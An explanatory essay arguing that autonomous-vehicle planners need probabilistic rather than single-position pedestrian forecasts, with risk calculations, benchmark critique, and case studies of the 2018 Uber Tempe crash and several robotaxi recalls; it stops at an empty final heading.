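# Why single-position forecasts of pedestrian motion are unsafe inputs to autonomous-vehicle planning

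## What a planner does with a forecast of where a pedestrian will be

The planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that uses forecasts to choose the vehicle's path and speed. It has to allow for where pedestrians are going as well as where they are, because they keep walking in the time a car takes to stop. Autonomous vehicles can share their planned paths with each other, but pedestrians don't share theirs, so the software has to estimate their movements, as Hetzel, Reichert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reliable Probabilistic Human Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Applications*. The simplest forecast gives one position for each future moment. Many researchers think this is too little information to plan a safe path, because a single position doesn't show how far off it may be. They want planners to work from probabilities instead.

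### From the sensors to the brakes

Most descriptions of driving software start from a modular design, in which each component does one job and passes on the result. In such a design, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the planner receives the predicted paths of surrounding road users from a prediction module, along with map data and the vehicle's own location. Some systems have no separate forecasting step. Autoware, an open-source driving package, is a convenient example of the modular design because its documentation is public.

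In an autonomous vehicle that uses LiDAR, the sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Detection software picks out the clusters of points that belong to a person, a car or a bicycle. Tracking software then links detections from successive scans, so that it treats a shape at the kerb and one half a metre further back a moment earlier as the same pedestrian, with a position and a speed. Forecasting software predicts where that pedestrian will go. The planner computes a trajectory for the vehicle, and control software converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

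Autoware's *Planning component design* describes the planner's output as a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations, usually 10 seconds long in steps of 0.1 seconds. One of the modules that contribute to this output, the "run out" module, deals with people who may enter the vehicle's path from the side. If a pedestrian on the pavement is moving toward the path, the vehicle slows or stops before the place where the two are forecast to meet. The road ahead is still empty at the moment of planning, so a planner without a forecast would have no reason to brake.

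The software repeats these steps several times a second. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* gives reference values, observed on the 2023 version, of 10 updates a second for the forecasts that reach the planner, 10 for the planned trajectory and 33 for the control commands. The planner therefore replaces a 10-second trajectory after about a tenth of a second. The update rate also limits how much computation each forecast or plan can use. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a limit of 100 milliseconds per plan. The learned planner it describes took 53 milliseconds and maintained about 10 plans a second over more than 600 planning cycles in simulation.

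The best argument for using a crude forecast is that frequent replanning corrects many of its errors before they do any harm. Software that predicts a pedestrian's position four seconds ahead revises that prediction about forty times before the four seconds are up, each time with newer measurements. But a correction helps only if it arrives while the vehicle can still act on it, which depends on the vehicle's stopping distance.

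### The distance a car needs

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. This example assumes that it starts braking 0.3 seconds after the sensor measurement and decelerates at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. During the delay the car covers 13.9 × 0.3 ≈ 4.2 m. Braking from speed v at a deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 13.9² / 14 ≈ 13.8 m, and a time of v/a, here about 2.0 s. The car therefore needs about 18 m and 2.3 s to stop. A person walking at an assumed 1.4 m/s covers about 3.2 m in that time, roughly the width of a traffic lane.

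So a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb when the car begins to react can be across its lane by the time it has stopped. Once the car is less than 18 m from the crossing point, braking alone cannot stop it short of that point, even if the forecast improves. The delay is the least certain of these numbers, and each additional tenth of a second adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance at this speed. Autoware lists response times among the things developers should measure but gives no reference values, and it treats the acceptable delay as dependent on the product and where it drives.

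Hard braking is also unsuitable for everyday driving. If the same car slows at a gentle 2 m/s², again an assumed figure, it takes about 52 m and 7.2 s to stop, and the pedestrian walks 10 m in that time. This partly explains why the forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead a forecast reaches, is usually 3 to 8 seconds. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, a driver-assistance system already on the road, uses a shorter horizon. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) gives it as 1 to 2 seconds, typically with simple models of motion, because the system acts only when a collision is close and the driver cannot avoid it. The system also reduces the speed of impacts it fails to prevent. An automated vehicle has to handle ordinary driving as well, and over the longer horizon a pedestrian has far more time to do something unexpected.

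### Forecasts and how researchers score them

A point forecast, which much of the literature calls deterministic, gives one position for a pedestrian at each future moment without stating its uncertainty. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over future positions, or a set of weighted sample paths. One can use a distribution to derive a confidence region, an area predicted to contain the pedestrian at a given moment with a stated probability, such as 95%.

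The *PredictedPath* message in ROS (the Robot Operating System, a common framework for connecting robot software) represents a forecast as a list of positions and headings, a time step, and a single confidence number between 0 and 1 for the whole path. A path with a confidence of 0.7 may be likelier than another with 0.2, but the message has no field for how far a pedestrian who broadly follows the path might stray from it. A planner needs to know whether that distance is 20 centimetres or two metres to decide how much room to leave.

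Researchers mostly judge forecasts by displacement error, the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances over all the steps of the forecast:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖forecast position at step t − actual position at step t‖, summed over t = 1 to T.

The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the forecast and actual positions at the last step. Suppose a forecast predicts that a pedestrian will continue straight along a pavement at one metre per second, but she slows and turns toward the road. The first coordinate below runs along the pavement and the second toward the road, both in metres.

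| Time | Forecast position | Actual position | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.2 m |
| 2 s | (2.0, 0.0) | (1.7, 0.4) | 0.5 m |
| 3 s | (3.0, 0.0) | (2.2, 1.5) | 1.7 m |

The ADE is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.7) / 3 = 0.8 m and the FDE is 1.7 m. If she had turned away from the road by the same amounts, both scores would be the same, although only a missed turn toward the road is dangerous when a car is approaching. The software also can't compute either score while driving, because both require her actual position, which it obtains only afterwards. Both scores measure a forecaster's average error over recorded paths, but a planner needs information about the particular pedestrian in front of the car.

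### The ETH/UCY test

For this purpose, researchers have mostly used two small collections of recordings, ETH and UCY, which they usually treat as one. ETH has two scenes and UCY has three. A fixed, raised camera filmed people walking in public places such as a university and a hotel entrance, and the data include only pedestrian paths, not vehicles. *MGTraj* (2025) counts 1,536 pedestrians across the five scenes.

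The procedure varies little between papers. *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes data that record each person's position 2.5 times a second, which researchers cut into sequences of 20 frames, or 8 seconds. The forecaster receives the first 8 frames (3.2 seconds) and predicts the remaining 12 (4.8 seconds). Researchers usually train the model on four scenes and test it on the fifth, as *ViTE* (2025) also does, so that the test scene is new to the model.

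A shared test makes results comparable, but this one only loosely resembles driving. Hetzel and colleagues object that a vehicle cannot wait 3.2 seconds for its first forecast, because by then the critical situation has usually passed. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels 44 m, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. They also cite work by Schoeller that found correlations between the five scenes, which weakens the claim that the fifth is really new. In that work, a slightly modified constant-velocity model, which assumes people keep their current speed and direction, scored about as well as far more elaborate forecasters.

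Many current forecasters produce 20 possible paths for each pedestrian but are usually scored only on the path closest to the one the pedestrian took. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) uses this rule and acknowledges that it favours models that spread their guesses over several different outcomes. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) reports that the forecaster SingularTrajectory has an ADE of 0.35 m and an FDE of 0.42 m on the ETH scene when only the best of its 20 paths counts. When the errors are averaged over all 20 paths, they rise to 1.47 m and 2.78 m. A planner has to act before the closest path can be identified, so best-of-20 scores are a poor guide to the errors it would face.

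### Uncertainty lost along the way, and the case for restoring it

This software represented uncertainty long before neural networks took over the forecasting. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which estimates a person's position and speed and how far off that estimate may be. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (2020) explains that the filter's prediction step, which moves the estimate forward in time, increases the uncertainty, while each new measurement reduces it.

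Repeating the prediction step without new measurements produces a forecast that becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches. Suppose the tracker's typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.2 m in position and 0.3 m/s in speed along the direction of walking. If the two errors are independent and the person keeps a constant velocity, the typical position error after t seconds is √(0.2² + (0.3t)²) metres. This is 0.7 m after 2.3 seconds, the time of the hard stop above, and about 1.5 m after 4.8 seconds.

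Such filters worked reasonably well for short forecasts but do worse further ahead. *Pedestrian Path Prediction with Recursive Bayesian Filters* (2013) compares several of them on people crossing, stopping, starting and turning into the road, at horizons below two seconds. A person who is about to stop or turn will not be on the line her current motion suggests, and widening the margin around that line is a crude way to allow for this. Neural networks trained on recorded paths can learn such patterns, but many of them dropped the error estimate that the filters provided.

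Some uncertainty information is lost when the track enters the forecaster. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, observed that many trackers produce uncertainty estimates, but most forecasters use only the most likely position and speed. The resulting forecasts are often overconfident, and the vehicle may then plan as if it had more free space than it has. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, found that most forecasters were still designed for error-free past tracks, although real trackers lose people, confuse one with another and place them slightly wrong.

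The other part of the loss occurs when the forecaster outputs a single position. Nayak, Eskandarian and Doerzaph (2022) wrote in *Uncertainty estimation of pedestrian future trajectory using Bayesian approximation* that in dynamic traffic, "planning based on deterministic predictions is not trustworthy". They also wrote that most forecasting models were deterministic, which may be too strong, since Ivanovic and colleagues had described forecasters' outputs as often probabilistic a year earlier. They argued that people change direction quickly and that point forecasts drift from the truth over long horizons or where several people interact, which raises the risk of collision. If the forecast instead gave a region that contains the pedestrian with a stated confidence, the planner could avoid the region or weigh the risk of entering it. They allowed that point forecasts may be good enough in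 some situations. The claim about planning was their motive for studying forecasts, and they did not test it on a planner.

Kress, Jeske and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* that traffic cannot flow efficiently among pedestrians and cyclists unless automated vehicles accept some very small risk. If that is right, a planner cannot refuse all risk, and its designer must be able to say how much it takes. The designer cannot calculate this from a single forecast position, but can from a forecast region if the region's stated probability is correct. For Hetzel and colleagues, this means that a planner should rely on regions said to contain the pedestrian with 90% probability only if they contain her in 90% of such forecasts.

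## How a single predicted position hides the risk of collision

A planner that uses point forecasts runs a collision check on each candidate path. For every moment of the plan, the check measures the distance between the space the vehicle will occupy and the pedestrian's forecast position. If the distance never falls below a required minimum, the check returns "clear". Otherwise, it returns "not clear". One clear path can be thousands of times more dangerous than another, but the planner cannot distinguish them.

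### Equal forecasts, unequal risks

Suppose a planned path leaves 1.5 m between the side of the car and a pedestrian's forecast position. Suppose also that the forecast's sideways error, toward the car or away from it, is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If we ignore the width of her body, the gap closes when she is at least 1.5 m closer to the car than forecast. The probability of this is Φ(−1.5/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

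If the standard deviation of the forecast error, σ, is 0.3 m, the 1.5 m gap is five standard deviations wide and the chance of it closing is about 3 in 10 million. The chance is 2.3% if σ is 0.75 m and 6.7% if σ is 1.0 m. The risk grows more than 200,000-fold across this range, but the check returns "clear" each time because it uses only the forecast position, which stays the same.

These values are all plausible. A σ of 0.3 m might suit an adult walking steadily along a pavement, and 1.0 m a child playing beside the road. The lowest risk, 3 in 10 million, depends heavily on the Gaussian shape, which makes large errors extremely rare. If one steady walker in 10,000 turned abruptly into the road, the risk from that alone would be more than 300 times as large.

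A planner can calculate the risk of collision if the forecast supplies a probability density, which is the probability per square metre of the pedestrian being at each place. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) draw a circle around the robot's planned position, with a radius equal to the sum of the robot's and the pedestrian's radii. Integrating the density over this circle gives the probability of collision at that moment. If several pedestrians are treated as independent, the probability of hitting at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of hitting each one. Ten people who each present a risk of 0.02% together present a risk of about 0.2%. A planner given only one predicted position per person could classify all ten as clear and miss this combined risk.

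The same integral can only give 0 or 1 for a point forecast, because all the probability is at one point. That would be right only if the forecast were exact. In a planning test with recorded pedestrians, *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) found that deterministic forecasts never matched the path people took.

### One person, two possible actions

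In the Gaussian example, the forecast is in the middle of the pedestrian's possible positions. This may not be true when she can choose between distinct actions, which forecasters call modes. Suppose she is standing at the kerb as a car approaches. She waits there with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 she walks and will be 3.5 m into the road when the car arrives. The car will occupy the strip between 2.6 m and 4.4 m from the kerb, so if she walks she will be in the middle of its path.

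Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has an 80% chance of waiting and a 20% chance of being 3.5 m into the road when a car arrives. The car will pass through a strip of road that starts 2.6 m from the kerb. A forecast of her most likely position puts her at the kerb, 2.6 m from the strip. A forecast of her average position puts her 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 m into the road, still 1.9 m from the strip, though she will almost never be there because she will either wait or be well into the road. The car's path looks clear under both forecasts, but the risk of collision is 20%.

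A neural network learns to output either the average position or the kerb, depending on which error its developers train it to minimise. The average position minimises the mean squared error, which Nayak and colleagues used to train their networks. In this example, that error is 1.96 m² for the average position and 2.45 m² for the kerb. The mean unsquared distance, on which ADE and FDE are based, is lower for the kerb, at 0.7 m against 1.12 m. Each position is the best possible answer by one of these measures, so more data or a larger network would not make the forecast show the possible crossing as long as the network can output only one position.

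Averaging can also produce a false alarm. If a person is equally likely to be still at the kerb or already at the far side of the road, 7 m away, her average position is 3.5 m from the kerb. The car would brake for someone who will almost certainly not be in front of it at that moment.

### When a single estimate is enough

Engineers have good reasons to plan from a single estimate, and in an important class of problems no other approach does better. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls a policy certainty equivalent if it treats an estimate as free of error and takes the action that would then be best. Such a policy is optimal if the system is linear (the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control and the noise), the cost is quadratic (it grows with the square of a deviation)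 and the noise is independent. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) calls this result a fundamental theorem of linear control theory.

A robot that has to stay beside a walking person shows why this works. Let the person's future position X have mean μ and variance σ², and let the cost be the square of the distance between X and the position a that the robot chooses. The expected cost is then

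E[(X − a)²] = (μ − a)² + σ².

Uncertainty adds σ² to the expected squared error whatever action a the robot chooses, so the best choice is the mean, a = μ, whether the standard deviation σ is a centimetre or a metre. With linear dynamics, the same argument holds over many steps, because the average future state is the one that average disturbances would produce.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) defines the cost of a collision as an indicator, which is 1 if there is a collision and 0 if there is none, multiplied by a severity that can rise with speed. As the pedestrian's position changes, this cost is zero up to the edge of the car's path and then jumps to the full severity. Its expected value is the severity multiplied by the probability of collision. Suppose that for the person at the kerb the severity is 1,000 and the probability of collision is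 0.2. The cost at her expected position, 0.7 m into the road, is zero, while the expected cost is 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Safety depends on the expected cost, but a planner that puts her expected position into its cost function calculates zero.

Uncertainty also changes which action is best, unlike in the quadratic case. If the forecast clearance is 1.5 m, driving on is sensible when σ is 0.3 m but reckless when σ is 1.0 m.

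Certainty equivalence may still be a good approximation even where it is not optimal. Messerer and colleagues proved that in smooth problems without constraints, the performance lost by ignoring uncertainty grows only with the fourth power of the noise level, so at low noise levels, halving the noise cuts the loss to about a sixteenth. Their result applies to controllers that replan at every step, as driving software does, and it helps explain why such controllers work so well in industry.

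They also tested where the result stops holding. A controller had to bring an unstable quantity close to zero while keeping it above −0.1, with a steep penalty for going below. At each of ten steps, noise pushed the quantity up or down by σ with equal probability. The fourth-power rule held for small σ but broke down at a σ of roughly 0.1 for the larger starting values, when the penalty near the limit began to affect the best plan. They concluded that methods that account for uncertainty do much better only when disturbances are large or constraints matter. A car passing a pedestrian has a similar constraint, and the disturbance can also be large over several seconds.

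The bounds that Bozkurt and colleagues derived for the loss also require a smooth cost, and they loosen as the estimation error grows. They guarantee little when the collision cost jumps by 1,000 between positions a centimetre apart.

Jafari, Hansson and Wahlberg (2025) provide a counterexample from a robot simulation in *Path Planning with Moving Obstacles Using Stochastic Optimal Control*. To save computation, they replaced an obstacle's random steps with their expected value. In the sample run they plotted, one of the methods they tested produced identical paths with and without this shortcut. That method limits how much the expected distance to the obstacle may shrink in the next step. Distance varies smoothly, so the distance to the average position is usually close to the average distance, and the method never has to calculate a probability of collision. The obstacle was also fairly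 predictable. Under their settings, about 96% of its steps fell within the same 90-degree range of directions. The shortcut is reasonable under these conditions, but the person at the kerb does not meet them.

### The risk at which braking pays

A planner has to turn a risk into a decision, and weather forecasters worked out a rule for this long ago. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson considers someone who can pay C to protect against a loss L. If the probability of the event is q, protection costs C and doing nothing costs qL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average whenever q is greater than C/L.

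A planner might assign a penalty of 1 to braking, for the delay and discomfort, and 1,000 to a collision. If braking reliably prevents the collision, it has the lower expected penalty whenever the risk of collision without braking exceeds 1 in 1,000. The table applies this threshold to the examples above.

| Situation | Result of the collision check | Risk of collision | Expected cost of driving on | Cheaper action |
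|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m clearance, σ = 0.3 m | Clear | 3 in 10 million | 0.0003 | Drive on |
| 1.5 m clearance, σ = 0.75 m | Clear | 2.3% | 23 | Brake |
| 1.5 m clearance, σ = 1.0 m | Clear | 6.7% | 67 | Brake |
| Person at the kerb | Clear | 20% | 200 | Brake |

A planner that receives no probabilities still has a braking threshold, even though nobody set it deliberately. If the forecast is the most likely position, the car brakes for the person at the kerb only if she is more likely to walk than to wait, so the threshold is 50%. That threshold would be right if a collision were only twice as bad as braking. If the forecast is the average position, the car brakes only once that position reaches the strip at 2.6 m, which requires a crossing probability above 2.6/3.5, or 74%.

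Richardson's analysis of rain forecasts shows that users with low cost/loss ratios (C/L) lose most from a yes/no answer. He calculated the value of forecasts, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in a day. For users with a C/L of about 0.3, the yes/no forecast provided up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect one. It gave no benefit to users below 0.2, for whom a missed event is so damaging that constant protection is the better policy. All users gained more from probabilities. The ratios he lists from real decisions range from 0.01, for loading fuel onto aircraft, to 0.125, for gritting winter roads. The car's ratio of 0.001 is a tenth of the lowest of these, and constant protection would mean braking for every pedestrian.

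The rule assumes that protective action always works, but a car that brakes late may still hit someone at a lower speed. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, although a car can slow slightly. Slowing slightly has much smaller drawbacks than a full stop, so it is justified at a lower probability of collision.

The figure of 1,000 is an illustration and surely too low, because a car that accepted a risk just under 1 in 1,000 at every encounter would hit someone about once in a thousand encounters. Raising the figure assigned to a collision to 1 million lowers the threshold to 1 in a million. A planner then needs very good estimates of very small probabilities, which few forecasters can supply. Because Richardson's rule requires reliable probabilities, a probabilistic forecast with badly wrong numbers could also lead to bad decisions.

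### Keeping a fixed distance

Designers who use point forecasts know the forecasts are wrong, so they usually require the car to stay a minimum distance from the forecast position. This margin addresses the first example. If every pedestrian's error had the same known distribution, a designer could choose a margin that kept the risk at exactly the chosen limit, and the planner would need no further information about uncertainty.

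A fixed margin puts a region of the same size around every forecast, but the size of the errors differs between people. To hold the risk to 1 in 1,000 with Gaussian errors, the margin must be about 3.1σ. That is 0.9 m for the steady walker, whose σ is 0.3 m, but 2.3 m for a σ of 0.75 m and 3.1 m for a σ of 1.0 m. A margin of 1.5 m is therefore more than the steady walker requires and too little for the other two. If the designer sets the margin at 3.1 m for everyone, the car will brake for people walking calmly along the pavement, and on a narrow street it may be unable to pass them.

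The accuracy of pedestrian measurements from a moving vehicle can vary widely, even before any forecasting begins. In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues predicted the movements of 11 recorded pedestrians, allowing for errors of 0.19 m to 0.96 m in measured position and 0.21 m/s to 1.5 m/s in measured speed. Over two seconds, the speed error alone adds 0.4 m to 3 m of uncertainty in position. The team also assumed that a person could accelerate by up to 0.6 m/s² in any direction, which adds as much as ½ × 0.6 × t², or 0.3 m after one second and 1.2 m after two. A margin that suits a forecast one second ahead is therefore too small for a forecast of the same person two seconds ahead.

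This method works less well for the person at the kerb. A margin around her most likely position has to exceed 2.6 m to reach the car's path. With a margin that large, the car would brake for everyone standing at a kerb, including people who are watching it and do not intend to cross. The margin also extends as far back over the pavement as it does into the road, although only the part towards the road matters for avoiding a collision.

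A designer can improve the margin by widening it for longer forecast horizons or for children. Planners that use point forecasts with suitable margins do well in some tests. But each refinement adds information about how uncertain a particular forecast is, and with enough of them the planner is using a rough probabilistic forecast. *Real Time Motion Planning Using Constrained Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2022) describes a planner for a car among other vehicles that uses both approaches. The planner keeps a fixed safe distance when the predicted paths come with high confidence, and penalises the probability of collision when they are considerably uncertain. To choose between the two, a planner needs a measure of confidence, which a point forecast does not include.

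### Planning again a moment later

Replanning has a better record than its simplicity suggests. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004. The program planned as if every action would have its most likely outcome, and replanned whenever something else happened. It beat most of the entrants that reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

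The program did best in tasks such as stacking blocks, where a failed action can be repeated. In other tasks, an unlucky outcome led to a dead end, a state from which no plan could reach the goal. The program had discarded those outcomes before planning and was, in the words of Yoon and colleagues, "completely unaware of them". It failed on most of these trials. The probabilistic planners were not always better, and in one such task all of them failed too. The comparison with driving is loose, but a car that can no longer stop before reaching a pedestrian is in this kind of dead end.

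Koschi and colleagues accept that a single predicted behaviour may be enough for short-term prediction, but they warn that a fatal collision could become unavoidable if the vehicle does not consider that an approaching pedestrian might try to cross at the last second.

Whether replanning can prevent a collision with the person at the kerb depends on when she steps out. The car can stop in time if she begins to cross, and the software recognises this, before the car is within its stopping distance, about 18 m at 50 km/h. If three quarters of the possible crossings begin early enough, replanning removes 15 of the 20 percentage points of risk. The remaining 5% is still fifty times the threshold of 1 in 1,000, and no later forecast can reduce it, although swerving might avoid some of these collisions.

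A planner that receives the 20% chance that the pedestrian will cross can slow the car to 25 km/h on the approach. At that speed, with the same reaction delay and hard braking, the car stops in about 5.5 m. It can therefore stop in time for far more of the possible crossings, and it loses only a little time if she waits. A planner that receives only the most likely forecast has no reason to slow the car until she moves. Replanning works well with a probabilistic forecast, so the case for it does not depend on point forecasts.

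Slowing down also gives the car time to gather information about what she will do, but a planner that treats its estimate as certain assigns no value to that information. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of an agent that can accept a penalty to find out the true state before it acts. A certainty-equivalent policy never does this, however small the penalty, because it treats its estimate as the true state.

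In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured controllers against a plan fixed in advance that uses no observations. They used a simple linear system with quadratic cost, where the quality of each observation depends on the action taken. Under some conditions, a controller that occasionally acted just to gain information had an advantage over the fixed plan that grew in proportion to the running time. The advantage of the certainty-equivalent controller, which treats its best estimate as exact, stayed below a constant however long the system ran. Their system is far simpler than a street, but a car faces a similar choice when it approaches a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. If the car slows down and moves slightly away from the van, it sees more of the space behind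 the van before it is too close to stop.

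## Wrong forecasts on public roads and how companies forecast now

The evidence described so far comes mostly from calculations and simulations. Investigators and manufacturers have also traced several collisions on public roads, including one that killed a pedestrian, to wrong forecasts. These cases confirm that a bad forecast can cause a crash, but they are weaker evidence against single-position forecasts in particular, because a probabilistic forecaster could have made the same mistake in most of them.

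### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

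Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then assigned it a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along its lane for a vehicle. It generated several possible paths from the goal and the object's earlier positions. The software gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

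| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast | In the car's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | No |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | No |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | No |
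| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary | Partly |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Moving along the car's own lane | Fully |

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had walked far enough to make that impossible, and the software detected an imminent collision only then.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. A rough calculation from those positions puts her in the car's path. She was about 3 m from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, whose edge was about 6 m from the kerb, based on the lane widths in the NTSB's report. She was therefore walking at roughly 1.8 m/s and would cover about 7 m in the remaining 3.9 seconds. The left lane was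 4.1 m wide, so she would be nearly 3 m into the car's lane when the car arrived.

A point forecast that assumed constant velocity from her true positions would therefore have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead, when the car was still 74 m away. Even under the software's limits on deceleration and how quickly it could build up, stopping from 72 km/h would have taken about 42 m. The crash is strong evidence against discarding a track and against leaving out a common behaviour. It doesn't show that a single forecast position was the problem, because Uber's software generated several paths and none of them crossed the road in time to help.

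The changing classification shows why the forecast should have represented uncertainty. The software alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for more than a second, so its labels were unreliable, yet each new label produced a definite forecast. If the software had allowed an unidentified object to move in any direction at 1.4 m/s, its possible positions after 3.9 seconds would have extended 5.5 m, well into the car's lane. That forecast would have justified slowing down even without the correct label.

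Other failures besides the bad forecast contributed to the woman's death. Because of false alarms, Uber had set the software to suppress braking for one second when avoiding a collision required harder braking than the design allowed. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 km/h, if the brakes had taken full effect at once.

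Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. This simple system would probably have saved her without forecasting her movement several seconds ahead.

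The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It addressed the forecasting failure in a separate finding, that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software. Those limits were foreseeable, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had reported occasionally meeting people who crossed outside crosswalks.

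After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version and found that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The new version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and included other changes, so the test can't show how much of the earlier braking came from better forecasting rather than better detection.

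### Four recalls that name forecasting

US manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In at least four of these reports, robotaxi companies attributed a collision to a wrong forecast. All four concern other vehicles rather than pedestrians, and the companies wrote the explanations themselves.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) concerns a tow truck that was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle through Phoenix in December 2023. The pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles.

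The second collision weakens the case for replanning as a safeguard. Replanning corrects random errors well because the next measurement will probably be off in a different way. It is less effective against an error built into the software, which can recur at every update and in every car running the same version. A probabilistic forecaster trained on ordinary traffic might also have assigned too little probability to the pickup's actual motion.

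Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, reported a similar problem with an articulated bus in San Francisco. In March 2023 the bus pulled out in front of a Cruise car, and its rear section hid its front section from the car's sensors. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it. A forecast that became less certain about the front section once it was hidden would have given more weight to the visible deceleration of the rear.

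Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the clearest example of misplaced confidence. When a car edged out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, a robotaxi traveling above 40 mph (64 km/h) could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan its path accordingly. By the time the prediction proved wrong, the robotaxi might be unable to avoid a collision. After an unoccupied Zoox vehicle hit a passenger car in Las Vegas in April 2025, injuring no one, Zoox updated the software on 270 vehicles.

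Zoox's wording suggests that its forecaster produced some measure of confidence, but the wrong one. If cars in this position stop 30% of the time but the forecaster puts the chance at 1%, a planner that relies on them to continue will underestimate its risk by a factor of thirty. Replacing a point forecast with a probabilistic one doesn't remove this danger unless the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies.

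In the fourth case, the car crashed even though its planner may have made a reasonable choice. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco when another car approached in a right-turn lane at about 40 mph, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight instead and hit the Cruise car near the rear. Shepardson (2022), in *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*, reported that two people were injured.

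This case resembles that of the pedestrian at the kerb, who would either wait or walk, except that here stopping was dangerous too. Stopping protected the car if the other driver turned but left it in his way if he didn't. A planner that considers only the predicted turn would treat stopping as safe. Cruise wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) that the software had to decide between "two different risk scenarios" and chose the one less likely to produce a serious collision. That may be true, since a good choice under uncertainty sometimes turns out badly. But Cruise also said its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. It counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind, and one incident is too few to tell a poor forecast from bad luck.

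### Pedestrian collisions since Tempe

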